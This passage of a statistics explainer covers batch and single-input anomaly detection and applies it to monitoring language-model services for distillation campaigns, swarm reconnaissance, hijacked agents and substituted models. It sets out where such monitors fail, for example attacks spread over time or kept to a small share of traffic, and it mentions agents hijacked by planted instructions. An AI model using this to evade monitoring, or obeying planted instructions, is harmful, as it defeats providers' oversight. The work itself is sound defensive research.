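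The normal density is high in the bulk, so anomalies there seldom reach the lower rows of this table. In the dense-cluster example, the anomaly density is at most ten times the normal density, so no input has more than a 34% chance of being anomalous. In a batch of 1,000, about 110 values lie within 0.1 of zero, and about 34 of them are anomalies. Narrowing the range to 0.05 leaves about 57 values, of which 19 are anomalies, so the share rises only from about 31% to 33%.

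The ranking is still useful to a reviewer. A reviewer who checked those 110 inputs would find 34 anomalies, compared with five or six in 110 inputs chosen at random. Someone who can look at the original photograph or query may also recognise an anomaly that the embedding can't separate from normal inputs.

The inputs can be ranked without knowing λ, the fraction of the test batch that is anomalous, but λ is needed to calculate each input's probability of being anomalous. If part of the embedding contains no anomalies, the ratio of test density to reference density there is 1 − λ, so λ can be estimated from that ratio. For example, if such a region holds 5,000 of 10,000 reference inputs and 4,750 of 10,000 test inputs, the ratio is 0.95 and the estimate of λ is 5%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the region contains some anomalies, the estimate will tend to be too low.

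### Striped textures

Grosso and colleagues used SPARKER's learned log density ratio f to find striped textures among ImageNet photographs. They converted f to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function and flagged images that scored above 0.95. This flagged 92.5% of the striped textures and 1.1% of the ordinary photographs. Many of the false alarms were photographs that also showed stripes.

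A score of 0.95 corresponds to a density ratio of 19. If that ratio were exact, at least 95% of the flagged photographs would be striped textures. The reported rates are consistent with this only if striped textures make up at least 18% of the batch. In a batch of 1,000 with ten striped textures, for example, those rates would give about nine correct flags and eleven false ones. Grosso and colleagues don't give the share for this sample. If it was below 18%, the model must have overestimated the ratio for some ordinary photographs.

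SPARKER's output also helps a reviewer describe the anomalies. Because f is a sum of contributions from a few kernels, the reviewer can group the flagged inputs by the kernel that responds most strongly. In a sample of butterflies, two kernels separated hybrids with two bright white spots on their upper wings from hybrids with one. A strongly negative f marks a region where the batch has fewer inputs than expected, and the reference inputs in that region show which kinds are missing.

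### Why the threshold needs held-out data

A model trained on the test sample learns some of the sample's chance patterns along with any anomalies. Suppose an embedding has 20 regions, each with 5% of normal inputs, and a model flags the region with the largest excess over the expected count. In a normal batch of 1,000, the fullest region contains about 63 inputs instead of 50. The model therefore flags about 6.3% of the batch it trained on, but only 5% of new normal inputs. This gap can be much larger for more flexible models.

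In their comparison of single-input detectors, Grosso and colleagues avoid this bias with a procedure called cross-fitting:

1. Split the reference sample and the test sample in half.
2. Train the model on one half of each, then freeze it.
3. Set a threshold that flags 5% of the other half of the reference sample.
4. Apply the threshold to the other half of the test sample.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and combine the flagged inputs.

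Every test input gets a score from a model that didn't train on it, but each model trains on only half of the anomalies.

This is how SPARKER caught the 22% of anomalies in the bulk bump mentioned earlier. Even with perfect knowledge of both densities, a detector would catch only about 57% at the same false-positive rate, because the bump overlaps so many normal inputs. SPARKER caught 20% of the added inputs inside a two-dimensional cluster, and the one-class detectors caught at most 6%. Most of the one-class detectors caught the inputs in the empty centre of the square, while SPARKER caught 67% of them.

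Cross-fitting controls the false-positive rate for single inputs. However, an excess of flagged inputs does not independently confirm that the batch is anomalous, because the same batch determined which region to examine. A fresh batch or a reviewer's labels would provide better confirmation.

### Combining scores for single inputs

The simplest way to combine the scores of individual inputs into a batch statistic is to average them. The average can miss a change that raises some scores and lowers others, as Grosso and colleagues note about the typicality test. Suppose normal embeddings follow N(0, 1) and the score is z², which averages 1. A batch of 1,000 contains 100 anomalies, of which 80 lie within 0.01 of zero and score almost 0, and 20 lie close to 2.24 or −2.24 and score about 5. The anomalies' scores add up to about 100, the same as 100 normal inputs would on average, so the expected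 batch average stays at about 1.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole distribution of scores detects the change. Normally 0.8% of scores are below 0.0001, but in this batch 8.7% are. This gap of 0.079 is well above the test's threshold of 0.045 with a reference sample of 10,000.

Another option is to pool conformal p-values, which put any detector's scores on a common scale. Fisher's method computes

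−2 Σ log p_i

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of p-values. Four inputs with p-values of 0.1 would each pass a test at the 5% level. Together they give 18.4, which has a p-value of about 0.018.

This calculation assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values share a calibration set. If that set happens to contain too few high scores, every new p-value tends to be too low. With large batches and equal numbers of calibration and test inputs, a nominal 5% false-positive rate becomes about 12%. With ten times as many calibration inputs, it is about 6%. For a continuous score, the p-values of normal inputs depend only on ranks, so a developer can find the right threshold by repeatedly drawing random numbers in place of both sets of scores and computing Fisher's statistic.

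### Making a list with few false alarms

A reviewer may want a list of suspicious inputs of which, say, no more than 10% are expected to be false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.1 × k/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share of false alarms below the target for conformal p-values, even though these p-values are dependent.

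*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) finds two simpler ways to deal with the dependence unsatisfactory. One divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which lowers it from 10% to 1.3% for 1,000 inputs. The other gives each test input its own part of the calibration set. With 10,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 test inputs, each p-value would use only ten calibration scores and could not fall below 1/11. The procedure would flag nothing unless at least 910 of the 1,000 inputs had that lowest value.

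The same procedure works with a classifier's scores if the classifier is cross-fitted. The held-out half of the reference sample is the calibration set, so the p-values are valid even though the classifier trained on anomalies in the other half of the batch. But no procedure can reliably list anomalies that the embedding doesn't separate from normal inputs. In the dense cluster, for example, about two-thirds of any list would be false alarms.

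### CADet

MMD compares similarities within samples with similarities between them, so it needs more than one input in each sample. *CADet* adapts the idea to a single image by making 50 altered copies of it, with random crops and flips. Its encoder trained to give altered copies of the same image similar embeddings. The method computes two averages:

- the in-similarity, between copies of the new image
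- the out-similarity, between those copies and copies of 300 held-out normal images

An input's score is its in-similarity plus γ times its out-similarity, and a low score means the input is unusual. The factor γ makes both terms vary equally. A second set of 2,000 normal images determines γ and also provides the scores used to compute a conformal p-value.

Anomalies tend to have lower average similarity both within a sample and between samples, so CADet adds the two averages, whereas MMD subtracts the similarity between samples. The table shows both averages for normal ImageNet photographs and two kinds of anomaly.

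| Images | In-similarity | Out-similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs | 0.972 | 0.321 |
| New classes (ImageNet-O) | 0.969 | 0.275 |
| Adversarial changes | 0.954 | 0.306 |

New classes mainly lower the out-similarity, by about 1.1 standard deviations. Adversarial changes mainly lower the in-similarity, by about 2 standard deviations, perhaps because they make it harder for the encoder to match the copies. With γ = 0.22, adding the terms gives average scores of 1.043 for normal photographs, 1.030 for new classes and 1.021 for adversarial changes. Subtracting them would give 0.901, 0.909 and 0.887, so new classes would score above normal photographs and adversarial changes below them.

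CADet had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of adversarial attack. The best competing method that also used no attack examples reached 0.74. On two collections of new classes, CADet averaged 0.83, slightly below the Mahalanobis distance's 0.85.

The same work also tested small batches with MMD. On ImageNet-O, CADet's single-image score had an AUROC of 0.82. The better of two versions of the batch test had an AUROC of 0.73 on five images and 0.98 on 20. The batch test was at a disadvantage on small batches because it compared each batch with a normal sample of the same size, while CADet used 300 normal images.

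CADet resembles MMD but is a one-class detector. The copies of an image show how the encoder responds to that image, but not how often similar images occur, so an extra beach photograph would get an ordinary score. The copies also add computing time, though using fewer of them may not reduce accuracy much.

### When the classifier learns the wrong difference

A classifier can find anomalies in the bulk only if the batch contains enough of them. If 1% of a batch of 1,000 inputs are anomalies from the dense cluster, the excess of inputs around zero is about 0.7 standard deviations. The largest chance excess among 20 regions of a normal batch is typically 1.9 standard deviations, so a classifier that searches all 20 will usually pick a chance excess and rank ordinary inputs highest. Amram and colleagues explain that the share of anomalies such a classifier catches depends on how many the data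 contain. A batch may still contain a few anomalies even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with the highest-ranked inputs.

A mismatch between the normal inputs in the two samples can be worse, because the classifier learns it better with more data. Suppose sunny weather makes brightly lit scenes 20% more common in a drone's photographs, so their density ratio is about 1.2. If anomalies make up only 1% of the batch, the ratio is 1.09 even where they are ten times as dense as normal data. The classifier would correctly rank every brightly lit scene above those anomalies. Amram and colleagues warn that such a mismatch will typically dominate training when anomalies are rare.

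In the search for a new particle, this error can create a false discovery. If the classifier's inputs are correlated with mass, the classifier can learn to recognise collisions from the chosen mass range. Selecting its highest-ranked collisions then produces a bump in that range made entirely of normal collisions. Physicists try to prevent this by leaving out correlated inputs, or by interpolating from neighbouring masses to build a better comparison sample.

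A developer who knows what kind of mismatch to expect can model it. Amram and colleagues describe an extension of the New Physics Learning Machine for uncertain simulations. Classifiers first learn how the reference density changes with a setting ν, which could be brightness in the drone example. The approximation is

p_ν(z) / p_0(z) ≈ exp(ν δ₁(z) + ½ν² δ₂(z))

where neural networks represent δ₁ and δ₂. The test then chooses the value of ν that best explains the batch without anomalies, and measures how much better the fit becomes when the model can also add an anomaly. A change in brightness no longer counts as evidence, but neither does an anomaly whose effect on the embeddings looks like a change in brightness.

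## Monitoring language-model services for attacks and substituted models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy abilities of the language model Claude. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. One typical prompt, harmless in itself, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The campaigns stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such prompts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A provider can look for this kind of collective anomaly with a two-sample test on embedded queries. To detect attacks that need only one input, the provider has to check each input separately.

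### Testing windows of queries

Liu and colleagues tested this approach on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. They embedded each query with an off-the-shelf encoder, then compared each window of 1,500 queries with 20 normal windows of the same size, using MMD averaged over four bandwidths. The window's score was the mean of the 20 results.

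The threshold was the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between two normal windows. This should give a false-positive rate of about 5%, but the measured rate was 0.3%. The threshold came from single comparisons, while each score was an average of 20 comparisons, which varies about half as much by chance if the reference windows are independent. With one reference window instead of 20, the false-positive rate was 5.3%. A threshold based on averaged scores would also raise the rate to about 5%, and the test would detect more attacks.

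Liu and colleagues adapted six other detectors to the same windows. Three of them score each query and average the scores. These are the Mahalanobis distance, DATE, which is a neural network that checks for replaced words, and an energy score based on distances to cluster centres. The other three compare queries with each other. PRADA uses nearest-neighbour distances, SEAT uses the share of very similar pairs, and CAP measures how much of the embedding space the queries cover.

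| Method | Normal windows flagged | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance, averaged | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| DATE, averaged | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| Energy score, averaged | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |
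| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |

When attack queries made up at least 10% of a window, MMD detected at least as many of these windows as each of the other methods and raised far fewer false alarms than all of them. At 5%, the comparison between MMD and the Mahalanobis distance remains unresolved.

On single queries, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.70 and DATE was no better than chance. If the Mahalanobis scores were Gaussian, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would catch about 18% of attack queries. If 10% of the queries in a 1,500-query window were attacks, the average score would rise by about 2.9 standard deviations of that average. Much of the improvement therefore comes from averaging many queries, as with the aerial photographs.

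Attack queries can also have unusually low scores. CAP detected 29% of windows made up entirely of attack queries when it raised alarms only for unusually high scores, and all of them when it also raised alarms for unusually low scores. Adding the low-score alarms increased its false-positive rate from 6.6% to 12.6%.

The reference sample has to be clean. When attack queries made up 5% of it, the MMD test flagged 63% of normal windows because they no longer matched the reference sample. Windows with 5% attack queries did match it, so the test flagged almost none of them.

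### Ordinary users also act together

Liu and colleagues took their normal test windows from the same datasets as the reference sample, so there was no drift between them. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, repeated the MMD test week by week on real chatbot conversations. The threshold was set to flag 1% of normal weeks, but the test flagged 11.6%. Topics change from week to week, and ordinary traffic can look coordinated. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts.

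Khilar added 50 simulated attacking accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week. The group test in the table searches for accounts whose queries are unusual when taken together.

| What the test examines | Normal weeks flagged | Maths campaign detected | Coding campaign | Broad mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each account separately | 5.3% | at most 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Groups of accounts | 0.7% | 93% | 62% | 1% |
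| All queries, simple shift test | 4.1% | 71% | 46% | 0% |
| All queries, MMD | 11.6% | 60% | 32% | 1% |

The group test led mainly because its threshold stayed accurate, although the simple shift test on all queries had a higher AUROC (0.97 against 0.88). Khilar calibrated each test on whole past weeks because shuffling accounts between weeks would break up the ordinary groups that the test has to tolerate.

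These results come from small populations in which the attackers made up more than a tenth of the accounts. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector was both well calibrated and sensitive. The group test also flags legitimate work that looks the same as copying. Simulated customers who ran a standard set of maths problems from 3 or 10 accounts triggered it in about 80% of weeks.

### Choosing the unit to test

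A provider can test the queries from one account, a group of accounts, a time window or the whole service. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day from 50,000 accounts, 20 from each. An attacker sends 2,000 of them from 100 accounts, all within one hour. A topic that normally accounts for 10% of queries accounts for 30% of the attacker's.

| Unit | Queries | Attacker's share | Excess on the topic, in standard deviations |
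|---|---|---|---|
| One attacking account | 20 | 100% | 3.0 |
| All 100 attacking accounts | 2,000 | 100% | 30 |
| The hour of the attack | 41,667 | 4.8% | 6.5 |
| The whole service for a day | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 1.3 |

Testing each account separately keeps normal queries out of the sample, but each sample then contains only a small part of the attack. An attacking account sends about six queries on the topic instead of two. Even if all 50,000 accounts were normal, about 560 would send at least six by chance, so a single attacking account doesn't stand out. The whole-service test has more data, but normal queries dilute the attack, and under the 1/λ² rule even a million queries are too few. The hourly window works only because the attack is short. If the attacker spread the same queries evenly over the day, the hourly excess would fall to about 0.3. The calculation also assumes that normal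 queries are independent, which Khilar's results show is too optimistic.

The group of attacking accounts gives by far the strongest signal, but the provider has to find that group among an enormous number of possible ones. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä point out in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) that a search for social-media accounts that act together can almost always find some, so a close-knit group alone is not evidence of a campaign. In the largest populations Khilar simulated, the attacking accounts would still have scored above the threshold as a group, but the search no longer found them.

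It helps to start from accounts that the provider has already identified. When Khilar's group test raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it named were attackers, but they were only 12% to 31% of all the attackers. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, looks for the rest by timing. Suppose 40 accounts each have a request in progress 20% of the time. If they are independent, the number active at once averages 8, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. If one program has eight workers that take turns using the 40 accounts, the number varies much less. The ratio

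R = Var(number of active requests) / Σ_i Var(active requests of account i)

is about 1 in the first case and well below 1 in the second.

In simulations of several kinds of campaign, timing statistics could be used to rank a campaign's remaining accounts with an AUROC between 0.92 and 1.00 within 20 minutes, given a fifth of its accounts to start from. But a company that spreads one queue of work over several accounts produces the same pattern, so the timing shows that accounts share software but not what the software is for.

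Providers can also use evidence from outside the queries' content, such as the network addresses and request metadata that partly helped Anthropic trace the three campaigns. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that newer measures cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, those measures include limits on access to Claude's reasoning, so the reduction doesn't measure how well any detector works. Anthropic also reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, a service with a million normal accounts could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them.

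### Reconnaissance by many identities

Reconnaissance means exploring a system to learn how it works, often before an attack. A group of software agents can divide the task so that each sends only a few valid requests. Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, simulated this with 10 to 10,000 scripted identities, each sending three requests to an artificial city service. They ran 440 tests covering four kinds of normal traffic and seven kinds of attack.

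Each identity sent only three requests, too few to trigger a limit on individual request rates. The detectors instead used features of the combined traffic, such as how widely the requests ranged over the service's data. Some attacks were clearly visible in these features. The study did not run a detector on single identities, so its results don't show how much combining the traffic helps.

One detector approximated MMD by comparing the average kernel features of recent requests with those of normal requests. At its calibrated threshold, it missed every attack. Tavakkoli and colleagues attribute this to an overly strict threshold. The threshold depended on the highest scores in 299 normal runs, some of which included bulk downloads and broad browsing. Each window also held at most 64 requests, which probably made the scores noisy.

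Other methods detected more, but mainly when they had trained on the same kind of attack.

| Method | Normal runs flagged | Attack types seen in training | New attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, one window at a time | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio, cumulative sum | 1.3% | 75% | 20.5% |
| Combined score, cumulative sum | 0.6% | 49% | 21.5% |

The likelihood ratio compares a model of normal traffic with a model of the two attack types used in training, so it is very sensitive to those two and nearly useless against the other five. A cumulative sum, the control chart described earlier, recovers some of the lost sensitivity by adding up weak evidence over many windows. The combined score detected no attacks with 10 or 100 identities, 31% with 1,000 and 86% with 10,000. It raised no false alarms in the 40 normal runs with 10,000 identities, but with so few runs the true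 rate could be as high as 7%.

An opponent who knows the detector may also shape inputs to resemble normal ones.

### When one input is enough

A single answer can do serious harm, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. A test on windows of 1,500 queries would run only after the service had sent the answer, and one query in 1,500 would hardly change the statistic. The service must therefore check every exchange, even if it has a good batch test.

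Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system with two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything. If it flags 5% of a million normal exchanges and the second stage refuses 1% of those 50,000, only 500 exchanges, or 0.05% of the total, are wrongly refused. But the second stage can't catch a dangerous exchange that the first one misses, so the first stage's threshold for flagging should be low.

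When attacks are rare, an alarm from a detector for single cases is also less likely to be correct. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that use the record of an AI agent's tool calls to judge whether an attacker's planted instructions had hijacked the agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold, it caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the others. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 80% in the test data, where half of the sessions were hijacked.

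### Checking which model a service runs

A customer can also test whether a service is running the model it advertises or has substituted a cheaper model or a compressed version of the original. The reference sample consists of responses from a trusted copy of the advertised model, and the test sample of responses from the service.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the tools chosen by the trusted copy and the service. Each of 20 tasks lists several equally suitable tools, such as different email programs, in random order. Models have stable preferences among such tools. The customer runs each task 50 times on each model, for 1,000 queries to each.

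The kernel is 1 if two responses come from the same task and choose the same tool, and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant factor, MMD² then becomes

T = Σ_k Σ_a (r_ka − s_ka)²

where r_ka and s_ka are the shares of responses to task k that choose tool a, in the reference sample and from the service. If the trusted copy picks three tools 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and the service picks them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time, the task adds 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.24 to T. The test shuffles the labels 1,000 times within each task and rejects at the 5% level.

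Wang and colleagues compared 36 models with one another and detected the difference in all 630 pairs. They also compared each model with itself and got no false rejections, although a test at the 5% significance level would produce about two on average. Smaller samples detected fewer differences.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Queries to each service | Pairs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 36.7% |
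| 20 | 5 | 100 | 65.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 91.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 100% |

With 100 queries, it was much better to run ten tasks ten times than twenty tasks five times.

Providers often add hidden instructions to a customer's query, which can change the wording of the answers even though the model is the same. Wang and colleagues added three such messages to each of five models. Their test, which compares tool choices, wrongly rejected 1 of the 15 combinations, while two tests based on the text of the answers rejected 10 and 8. Adding a single space made one of the text tests reject three of the five models. Tool choices suit this purpose because they are mostly unaffected by changes in wording that the customer doesn't care about. With only 15 comparisons, though, the tool-choice test's true false-positive rate under hidden instructions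 could be as high as 30%.

Of nine services run by other companies, the tool test accepted seven as genuine, while one text test accepted one and the other accepted two. Nobody outside those companies knows which models they were running, so these results can't show which test was right. Wang and colleagues warn that a rejection doesn't prove substitution, because long hidden instructions can also change which tools a model picks. A customer who ran the test every day at the 5% level would wrongly suspect an honest provider about 18 times a year, so it makes sense to repeat a failed test with new queries before accusing the provider.
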